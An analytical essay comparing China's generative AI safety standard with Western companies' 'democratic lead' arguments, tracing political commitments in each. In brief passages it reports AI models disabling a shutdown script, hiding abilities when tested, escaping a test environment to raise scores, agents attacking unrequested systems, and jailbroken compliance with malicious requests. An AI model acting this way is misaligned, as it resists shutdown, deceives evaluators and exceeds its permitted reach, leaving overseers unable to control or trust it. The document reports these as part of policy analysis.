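# Political commitments inside Western definitions of AI safety

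## Why China's definition of AI safety is called political

Most people who work on AI safety agree that it means preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, but they disagree about which harms count, and harms to whom. Nearly everyone includes a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, but only some include one that urges its users to overthrow their government. Governments have written such choices into laws, technical standards and testing programmes, and the companies that build the most capable models have written them into their own policies.

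Western writers often call China's definition of AI safety political because it protects the Communist Party's hold on power (its *regime security*) as well as the Chinese public. Chinese officials and some Western critics reply with the *symmetry claim*, that Western definitions are political in the same way but benefit different groups. They point to appeals to democratic values, exemptions for military use and documents that treat a rival state as the danger. Some who reject the symmetry claim hold that AI is safe only if democracies lead in building it, while others hold that preventing catastrophe serves every country alike. Separately, people on the American right have complained that AI safety had become a way to advance progressive politics.

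China is the usual term of comparison in these arguments, and the comparison can be no better than one's account of the Chinese rules.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers usually use "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against attack by an adversary. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers saw a change of purpose, but the name would have stayed the same in a Chinese translation that used *anquan* for both words.

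The main Chinese standard on the subject presents the same difficulty. Its own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used "safety" in most places in its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), judging that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

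*Anquan* also appears in the phrase *guojia anquan*, which means both national security and state security. Hellström's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, defines the phrase as the consolidation of the Party's ruling position and its protection from threats at home and abroad. It covers military and economic matters, as well as culture and social stability. So an official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a model that does not malfunction, one that resists hackers, or one that does not threaten the Party's position. To tell which, one has to look at what the regulators list under the word.

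### The standard for generative AI services

Two Chinese state agencies, the market regulator and the standardization administration, issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. A national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260) proposed and administers it. The drafting bodies include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several leading universities, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The standard applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and primarily to those with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This wording suggests that the drafters were worried about AI's influence on public opinion and collective action.

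An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Another, on how to assess a service, sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting terrorism; obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
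| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health; defamation; breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy; answers of no help to the user | 20 |

The dispute is about three of the eight items in the top row: incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system; danger to national security and the national interest, together with harm to the national image; and separatism, together with anything that undermines national unity and social stability. Most of the other items cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful falsehoods, categories that a content moderator anywhere would recognise. The final item is a catch-all for whatever else Chinese law prohibits.

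A provider must apply the list when it collects training data and when it assesses the model. Before collecting data from a source, it must sample the source and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content that poses any of 29 of the 31 risks. For assessment, it must build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must refresh every month. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

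Two smaller question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions the model should decline to answer. The other contains at least 500 it should answer, on topics such as China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A provider therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid Chinese politics, because the model has to answer these questions while still avoiding the listed risks.

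The 31 risks do not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes the direction of the people responsible for it. The items on terrorism and on endangering another person's health might cover a recipe for a nerve agent, but the standard does not list that risk separately. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* made the same observation about the final versions of China's first national AI security standards, which, like the drafts, dealt with current harms and not with the emerging risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The standard omits these risks partly because it is a rulebook for public-facing content services, which shouldn't be expected to cover everything a government fears from AI.

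### The sample questions

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, made the best-known statement of the charge against China. In 2025, before the standard took effect, he argued that it includes safety for citizens but puts the regime's political security first. His most striking evidence is a set of sample test questions that illustrate the core-values items. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as a case of "undermining national unity". Academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism, and bad international opinion of China can count as a national security risk.

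These questions went on sale in 2024 as a supplement to the standard and are not part of it. A body that played a key part in drafting the standard helped write them. They are good evidence of how people close to the drafting understood the categories, but weaker evidence of what a regulator will require.

Colville also tested some of this on three Chinese chatbots, asking each in English whether it could recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek recommended none and offered assurances about the government's efforts to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes and praised official ones. On Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was no democratization process there. Colville used only a handful of prompts, and the standard cannot have directly caused these answers because it was not yet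 in force, though TC260 had published a forerunner more than a year before (translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, which suggests that its answer came from the model itself and not from a filter on the company's own website.

Translators at CSET read a companion draft standard on training data in much the same way. In their introduction to the draft, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, they wrote that it defines safety and security to include people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of content that criticizes Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. The charge that China's definition is political is therefore sound on this narrow point, since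 some of what Chinese regulators call AI safety is regime security.

### What the charge leaves out

The committee behind the standard also publishes a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, and revises it every September. The second version, published in 2025, changed some Western minds. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found unwavering attention to politically sensitive content in that version, alongside risks that would fit in a Western safety policy.

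On misuse, Framework 2.0 warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI systems to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposes that developers keep sensitive material of this kind out of training data. It also warns that criminals could retrain models whose weights anyone can download, and that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy for this last problem unsatisfying, since it amounts to a call for better assessment. On loss of control, the framework calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a new grading scheme that runs from low to extremely serious risk.

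These concerns predate 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version of the framework already mentioned weapons knowledge and, as an extreme scenario, an AI with self-awareness beyond human control. The resemblance to Western concerns also goes beyond vocabulary. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets its threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage, which is consistent with both the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan and California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI.

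The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further on loss of control. One passage describes models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities after detecting a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

For now, all this should carry less weight than the standard, partly because the framework is guidance. A Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) called version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that control of political content has been the core driver of China's *binding* AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control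 but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Beijing had raised misuse and control for discussion but had not yet decided its position on them.

Still, guidance from the committee that writes the standards tends to become standards. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 had a draft plan for turning it into technical standards, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by late 2025. Critics are right, so far, that regime security comes first in the rules companies must obey, but it is wrong to say that China's definition of AI safety is *nothing but* regime security. The same risk can also threaten both human safety and the regime. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears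 the risk that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's".

### Four questions to put to any definition

The features that make the Chinese case interesting are not peculiar to China. They suggest four questions that one can put to any government's or company's definition of AI safety:

1. Whose interests does it protect?
2. Which actors or uses does it leave out?
3. Whom does it name as the danger?
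4. Do its authors declare their commitment, or present it as technical?

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) treats AI safety as a "boundary object", a notion that different communities can share without agreeing on its meaning, and argues that asking "safety for whom?" exposes the disagreement. Official answers to that question tend to be long lists. TC260's 2026 framework protects the lawful rights of the public, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. Such a list does not show which interests take priority when they conflict. The standard is more informative because it requires at least 50 test questions on subversion and at least 20 on privacy.

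What a definition leaves out can be as revealing as what it covers. Many countries have a *national-security exemption*, a clause that removes military, defence or intelligence uses from the scope of a law or policy. The Chinese standard has no such clause among its requirements. One is hardly necessary, because the standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, which excludes a model that an army or a ministry uses internally.

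A drafter can define a danger by describing a kind of conduct, such as helping someone build a bomb, or by pointing to a particular state, which is *adversary naming*. TC260's 2026 framework comes close to adversary naming in a passage on supply chains, which blames "individual countries" for using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It doesn't name the countries, but most readers will know which are meant. American officials raise the same issue when they single out Chinese models for testing.

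### Three charges that people run together

The question about declaration needs more care, because "political" can mean at least three things.

Calling a definition of AI safety political can mean that it contains values. Every definition of safety does, since somebody has to decide which harms are serious. The discrimination items in the Chinese standard, for example, rest on the judgement that a model should not demean people for their sex or their health. People may disagree with that judgement, but it does not benefit any particular party or state.

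Calling a definition political can mean that it favours a particular state, alliance, party or form of government. That is a *political commitment*, and the item on subversion is a plain example. The commitment is stated openly, since the item appears under a heading about socialist values and mentions the socialist system by name.

Calling a definition political can also mean that someone has passed off a political commitment as a neutral technical finding. This *disguise charge* is the most serious of the three because it alleges bad faith. It presupposes a political commitment, which in turn presupposes values. But a definition that contains values may not favour anyone, and one that favours someone may do so openly.

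The charge of disguise is weak against the text of the Chinese standard but stronger against the scores it produces. A provider that reports 95 percent of its answers as "qualified" combines answers about Taiwan and answers that leak a telephone number in one figure, and a customer who sees only that figure cannot separate them. Colville makes a similar complaint about a pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The English text promised "AI safety and security", and some Western readers gave those words their usual Western meaning. Whether this was disguise or only a translation problem depends on what the signatories expected foreigners to understand, and Colville offers no evidence about that.

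Two clauses from the Chinese documents show how the questions and the charges fit together. The first is the item against inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. It protects the existing political order and the governing party, and offers nothing to a citizen who would prefer a different system. It applies only to public services. The danger it describes is a kind of conduct, not a foreign state, although only opponents of the system can be guilty of that conduct. The clause contains values and a political commitment, and it declares that commitment without disguise.

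Framework 2.0 includes a measure against AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It protects anyone such a weapon could reach, including the citizens of China's rivals, and the danger it addresses is extremist groups and terrorists. The measure assumes that mass death is bad, but governments that agree on little else agree on that, so there is no obvious commitment to declare or hide. Exemptions are harder to judge, because the passages that Sheehan and Singer quote concern terrorists and don't mention a state's own weapons laboratories. A rule that keeps dangerous knowledge from everyone may have exactly the same wording as one that exempts the government's own weapons scientists. Readers can tell them apart only by finding the clause on scope, which is often at the other end of the document.

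## The view that AI is safe only if democracies lead

The Chinese standard ties AI safety to a political system by listing subversion of the socialist order among its risks. Some Western AI companies also tie safety to a political system, arguing that the arrival of very powerful AI will go well only if democracies build the most capable models first. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made this case at the greatest length. After an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic listed leadership by democratic societies first among three subjects that needed more urgency, ahead of security risks and economic disruption. That list still treated leadership and safety as separate subjects, but fifteen months later the company was arguing that safety depends on who leads.

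### The argument step by step

The fullest version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that imagines two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese developers trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster. The reasoning behind the scenarios comes down to six premises:

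1. Within a few years AI will be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among states.
2. The political system in which developers build the most advanced AI shapes the rules for it. Those rules help determine whether the technology is safe, whose security it protects and whose interests it serves.
3. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that need has limited them. Powerful AI may remove it.
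4. A government that controls the best models can turn a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, into military strength within weeks.
5. When rivals are neck and neck, companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. A clear lead relieves the pressure.
6. China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded developers near the frontier. America and its allies can still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but only if they act soon.

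Anthropic concludes that democracies must lead. It asks governments to close the gaps in export controls on advanced chips, to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones (a practice called *distillation*), and to promote American AI abroad. It focuses most on chips because it thinks China cannot make enough of its own. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

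The moral argument depends mostly on the third premise. A police state needs informers, censors and guards, any of whom may refuse an order or deliberately ignore an offence, whereas software that reads every message will not. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and the monitoring of communications. It expects frontier AI to make such a system cheaper and more pervasive.

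The fifth premise is a reason to want one country well ahead, whatever its form of government, because two democracies in a close race would put the same pressure on their companies. Only the second, third and fourth premises give reasons for that country to be a democracy, so someone could accept either half of the argument without the other. Researchers also disagree about whether a lead makes developers more cautious in practice.

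Anthropic's claim is slightly weaker than the view that AI is safe only if democracies lead. Anthropic says the transition is "less likely to go well" if authoritarian governments set the frontier, which allows that it could go badly under a democratic lead or well under a Chinese one.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the argument to the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

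His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

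Amodei sets a limit on the second step, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*, a critical response to the essay. In his view, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slow by more, the Chinese projects pull ahead. American companies can therefore spend one month on safety for every month they are ahead.

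Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in May 2026, Anthropic itself estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". In July, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The lead therefore seems too short for the United States to take the extra year Amodei wants and stay ahead, unless the lead grows or China slows down too. This explains why a proposal for restraint comes with a demand for stricter export controls, which Anthropic sees as the source of the extra time.

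In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and some control over the general pace of development. He also wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

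Anthropic thinks safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. That may be right about bargaining, since the stronger party usually gets better terms. This approach also means asking China to cooperate on safety with a country that is openly trying to keep it behind.

### Protection from one's own government

The premise about human enforcers applies to elected leaders too. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but would not have to persuade an army of obedient drones.

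In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the AI he has in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He considered who might use it to seize power. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with competitive AI second, ahead of other autocracies and of AI companies. Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate when a country directs them at its own citizens. He found it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons and for AI that advises on strategy, since a democracy might need both to defend itself.

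According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei thinks democracies can legitimately use the same tools against autocracies that they should not use at home, and he wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Some people living under those governments might welcome uncensored news, but a rule that forbids a practice at home and permits it against foreigners is a political commitment, because it protects the members of a political community rather than people in general.

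In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned the warning into proposals for American law. It proposed letting a court or legal panel switch off autonomous weapons, and banning fully autonomous weapons from use inside the country. The government would no longer be free to buy personal data in bulk from private companies and analyse it. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. Amodei is the best-known advocate of a democratic lead, but he thinks democracies cannot yet hold that lead safely, because existing legal and constitutional protections are not fully equipped for powerful AI.

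Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank set up to advise the Australian government on defence and strategy, start from the same danger but do not base their argument on democracies leading in AI. In The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), they objected that Silicon Valley's usual definition covers a chatbot that encourages self-harm but leaves out abuse by governments. They want the definition to include human rights and civil liberties. Their recommendations, given in full in Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, include a duty to disclose hidden moderation filters, legal protection for people who test AI systems, and limits on exporting surveillance technology. They warn that companies in open societies could follow the Chinese path if guided only by profit.

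*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), the report behind the article, documents abuses of AI in China. AI now does much of the country's online censorship, and the state uses it in policing, courts and prisons. The state is also funding language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, for the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in them. This is good evidence that a government can build its politics into AI, which supports part of Anthropic's second premise.

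The report's general claims are weaker. Ryan and colleagues write that the Chinese system does not define safety as protecting users from harm or bias, yet the standard they cite also covers discrimination and violations of other people's rights. They acknowledge that predictive policing and automated welfare systems have done harm in liberal democracies, but distinguish the two cases by intent: "in pluralistic systems, harm results from neglect; in China, it's engineered by design". This distinction is too simple, and they themselves concede that harm in liberal systems is only "typically" unintended. Legal and political remedies would be a better basis for it, since someone wrongly pursued for a welfare debt in a democracy can sue the government or help vote it out. The Human Rights Foundation funded the report, as its opening pages disclose. Alex Colville, who made the best-known case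 against the Chinese standard, reviewed the report, so it should not count as independent confirmation of his reading.

ASPI's definition has one advantage over Anthropic's for anyone who wants a standard that applies to every country, because it tests whether a government protects people from state abuse. Any government can fail that test, including those of the United States and Australia. A requirement that democracies lead does not by itself include such a test.

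### What the texts mean by "democratic"

OpenAI has used the word "democratic" even more freely than Anthropic. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a newspaper article on the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. As Fortune (2024) quoted it, the democratic side consisted of "the United States and allied nations". The following May, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad and provide local versions of ChatGPT. This time it defined democratic AI as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were letting people choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", and maintaining a free market. In a companion document on security, OpenAI more bluntly lists a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles.

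On 4 February 2025, Google removed its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). In the post presenting its new principles, *Responsible AI*, two Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They said companies and governments with those values should create AI that supports national security, among other aims. Under the new principles, Google promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks case by case.

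These texts use "democratic" in at least three senses: a government that voters can remove, a set of individual rights, and an alliance led by the United States. What it takes to count as democratic depends on which sense a text uses.

| Text | Main sense of "democratic" | What it takes to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *2028* | Elected government | Being one of America's democratic allies; the policy proposals favour American chips and models |
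| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Elected government with legal limits on its use of AI | Rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards; a country that is not a natural ally may join if it meets the standards |
| Altman's 2024 article | Alliance with the United States | Sharing "our values" |
| OpenAI for Countries | Individual freedom and free markets | A partnership with OpenAI, coordinated with the US government, and investment in its Stargate data centres |
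| Google, *Responsible AI* | Individual rights, stated as values | No test given |
| ASPI, *The party’s AI* and related article | Individual rights against the state | Transparency, accountability and free expression in the design of AI systems |

Writers can switch between these senses because they often coincide, but a country can hold fair elections and still spy on a minority, or protect its citizens' rights and still decline to buy American products. Even the first sense is ambiguous. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distinguishes a democracy that lets people with different values live together from one in which the majority imposes its own. A majority can vote for surveillance, so elections alone would not prevent the repression that worries Anthropic.

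Amodei's June essay deals with the problem best of these texts. He writes that the most powerful nations should be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". If such protections are enough, elections matter mainly as a way to get them. His proposed coalition would share chips among its members and deny them to outsiders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this plan "Cold War logic". But the coalition would have a condition of entry, which an elected government that used AI to repress its people would presumably fail. It is unclear whether the other members would expel the United States for doing so.

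### Lead in what, and by how much?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't just stop developing AI while China continues, but he says Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a Chinese lead and a Chinese victory. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores, robotics, cyber defence, manufacturing or the number of factories that use AI, and different countries may be ahead in each. He argues that a specific gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, and that moving up one place on a leaderboard changes very little. An example of a gap that matters is an ability to attack power grids in ways the other side can neither detect nor repair.

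The *2028* paper, which appeared four months before the essay he was criticising, answers some of this. Anthropic distinguishes competition over model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first but admits that capability alone is not enough. It also says how large a lead it wants, but doesn't show how a 12-month advantage in models becomes a decisive advantage in anything else.

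The fourth premise is supposed to fill that gap, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes it most strongly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he replies that general-purpose technologies spread through armies over decades. Electricity affected armies more by gradually changing communications, transport and logistics than by producing striking new weapons. He notes that Anthropic's figure of "weeks" rests on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing equipment has become very short, but a country fighting for survival is a poor guide to how fast armies change in peacetime.

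History may be a poor guide here too, because software does not need new wiring. Anthropic's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to help fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025, and attackers could presumably search for bugs at a similar speed. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for cyberattacks but much less plausible for drones, which have to be manufactured, maintained and transported.

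Ding also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. The American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove the Chinese censorship and offered that version to its customers. This suggests that a model need not keep the politics of its country of origin. However, outside firms can retrain a model this way only if its weights are public, and Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

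*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes the more basic objection that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. To show that this repression endangers people elsewhere, proponents must argue that China would conquer other countries or export its tools of repression to them. Anthropic claims both, and ASPI's researchers call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Selling that technology to a willing autocrat is harmful, but it falls well short of setting the world's rules. The blogger thezvi, who supports export controls, added that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

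Finally, Bauschard asks whether the state would still control the AI. He thinks Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as a weapon the Chinese state controls. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control, and that *even if* they keep it, they could dominate democracies militarily.

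In the same passage, Amodei refers to "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Yet one of his two reasons for slowing down is the OpenAI incident, in which an American company's agents pursued such goals, and he mentions similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American developers cannot yet control their most capable systems, a democratic lead means that the first uncontrolled AI will probably be American, and its being built in a democracy would not help its victims.

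### Why a system of government should vouch for companies

Anthropic's second premise is about political systems, but private companies build America's frontier models, and voters don't choose their directors or decide how they train a model. The political system arguably still matters, because companies in a democracy answer to courts and to laws that elected representatives can change, and journalists can investigate them. Chinese companies operate under the Party's control. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Party would have been the first to use it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this argument has "some validity" because Chinese regulations might require a developer to report the software vulnerabilities it finds to the government, but he thinks it is unclear whom those regulations cover.

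Anthropic also points to differences in conduct. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

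Those are large gaps, but they support the premise only if American companies behave better *because* they operate in a democracy. Amodei's own writing suggests that much of the good behaviour was voluntary. Several American states have passed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 Amodei said that disclosure was no longer enough, and called for binding rules modelled on aviation, with government power to block a dangerous release. In November he was still outlining what such a law might contain. A company can withdraw voluntary commitments, as Google did with its weapons pledge. Operating in a democracy is a reason to trust a company to the extent that the democracy has passed laws and enforces them, and on Amodei's account the United States had not yet passed the most important ones.

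He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies, and wants checks on both. Anthropic's own check is a trust that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, an arrangement that is unusual for a business but not democratic.

A further difficulty is that people outside the United States do not elect the government in question. When Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic to a US Senate committee, he said that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". Customers in Germany or Kenya might reasonably ask where their own interests rank. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the US government made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. This apparently refers to the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable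 models, which the government lifted after the company added safeguards. The government may have had good reasons, but users in allied democracies lost access because of a decision by officials they had no part in electing. The Chinese government has a similar complaint.

*OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* (Hendrix, 2025) asks whether working closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI while democracy falters in the United States. The other governments that OpenAI partners with may raise similar concerns. In The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said that partnering with states raises serious questions about protecting human rights "against government demands". OpenAI promises to localise ChatGPT for each country's culture, but some governments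 regard censorship as part of their culture.

### A commitment in plain sight

The democratic-lead argument favours one group of states, and its advocates say so. Anthropic names the Chinese Communist Party throughout its paper. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) reported with some disgust that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". OpenAI's first guiding principle for its foreign partnerships is to extend and maintain its technology leadership. These commitments appear in the first few lines, so the charge that they are disguised does not easily fit.

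The companies also have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that global expansion is one key to making OpenAI's investments pay off. Anthropic would profit if governments kept its Chinese competitors short of chips. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false or secret.

A milder complaint, that the word "democratic" can change meaning partway through the argument, is more convincing. A reader who supports "democratic" AI because they want it to respect individual rights may end up having endorsed American data centres. Google's change of policy comes closest to concealment. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing pledge on weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson referred it to the blog post about democracies and their values, which did not mention the pledge.

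## The view that Western AI safety protects a bloc of states

Anthropic and OpenAI say openly that they want the United States and its allies to stay ahead. People who make the symmetry claim see a much wider problem. They think Western AI safety in general protects America, its allies and their industries, much as China's rules protect the Communist Party.

Two groups with different aims make this argument. Chinese officials, newspapers and engineers are defending a national industry against American restrictions. Critical scholars in the West and the Global South object to the influence of rich countries and large companies, and some of them study Beijing just as critically.

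### The Chinese replies

The dispute began before Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and on 9 September China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the accusation further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power, and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented these remarks as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry made them three days before his essay appeared.

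China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to Anthropic's CEO by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes a harsher editorial from the state-run newspaper Global Times, which described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back and shutting it out of AI governance. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is an appeal to everyone's safety and not only China's.

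Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, made the best of these arguments in a Global Times article that People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while proposing restrictions meant to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

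Strictly speaking, the two aims are compatible. The United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting the export of advanced technology to it. But those treaties limited forces of roughly equal strength, so each side could see what it gained. Amodei is offering China an agreement that would keep it behind America, at least for the years he thinks matter most. Xiang's objection shows that this is a poor offer more than a contradictory one. It also supports the symmetry claim, because Amodei would normally slow down only by the length of America's lead, which means his plan usually puts primacy before caution when the two conflict.

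Other critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models that compete with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that if the public comes to believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and market value. He added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

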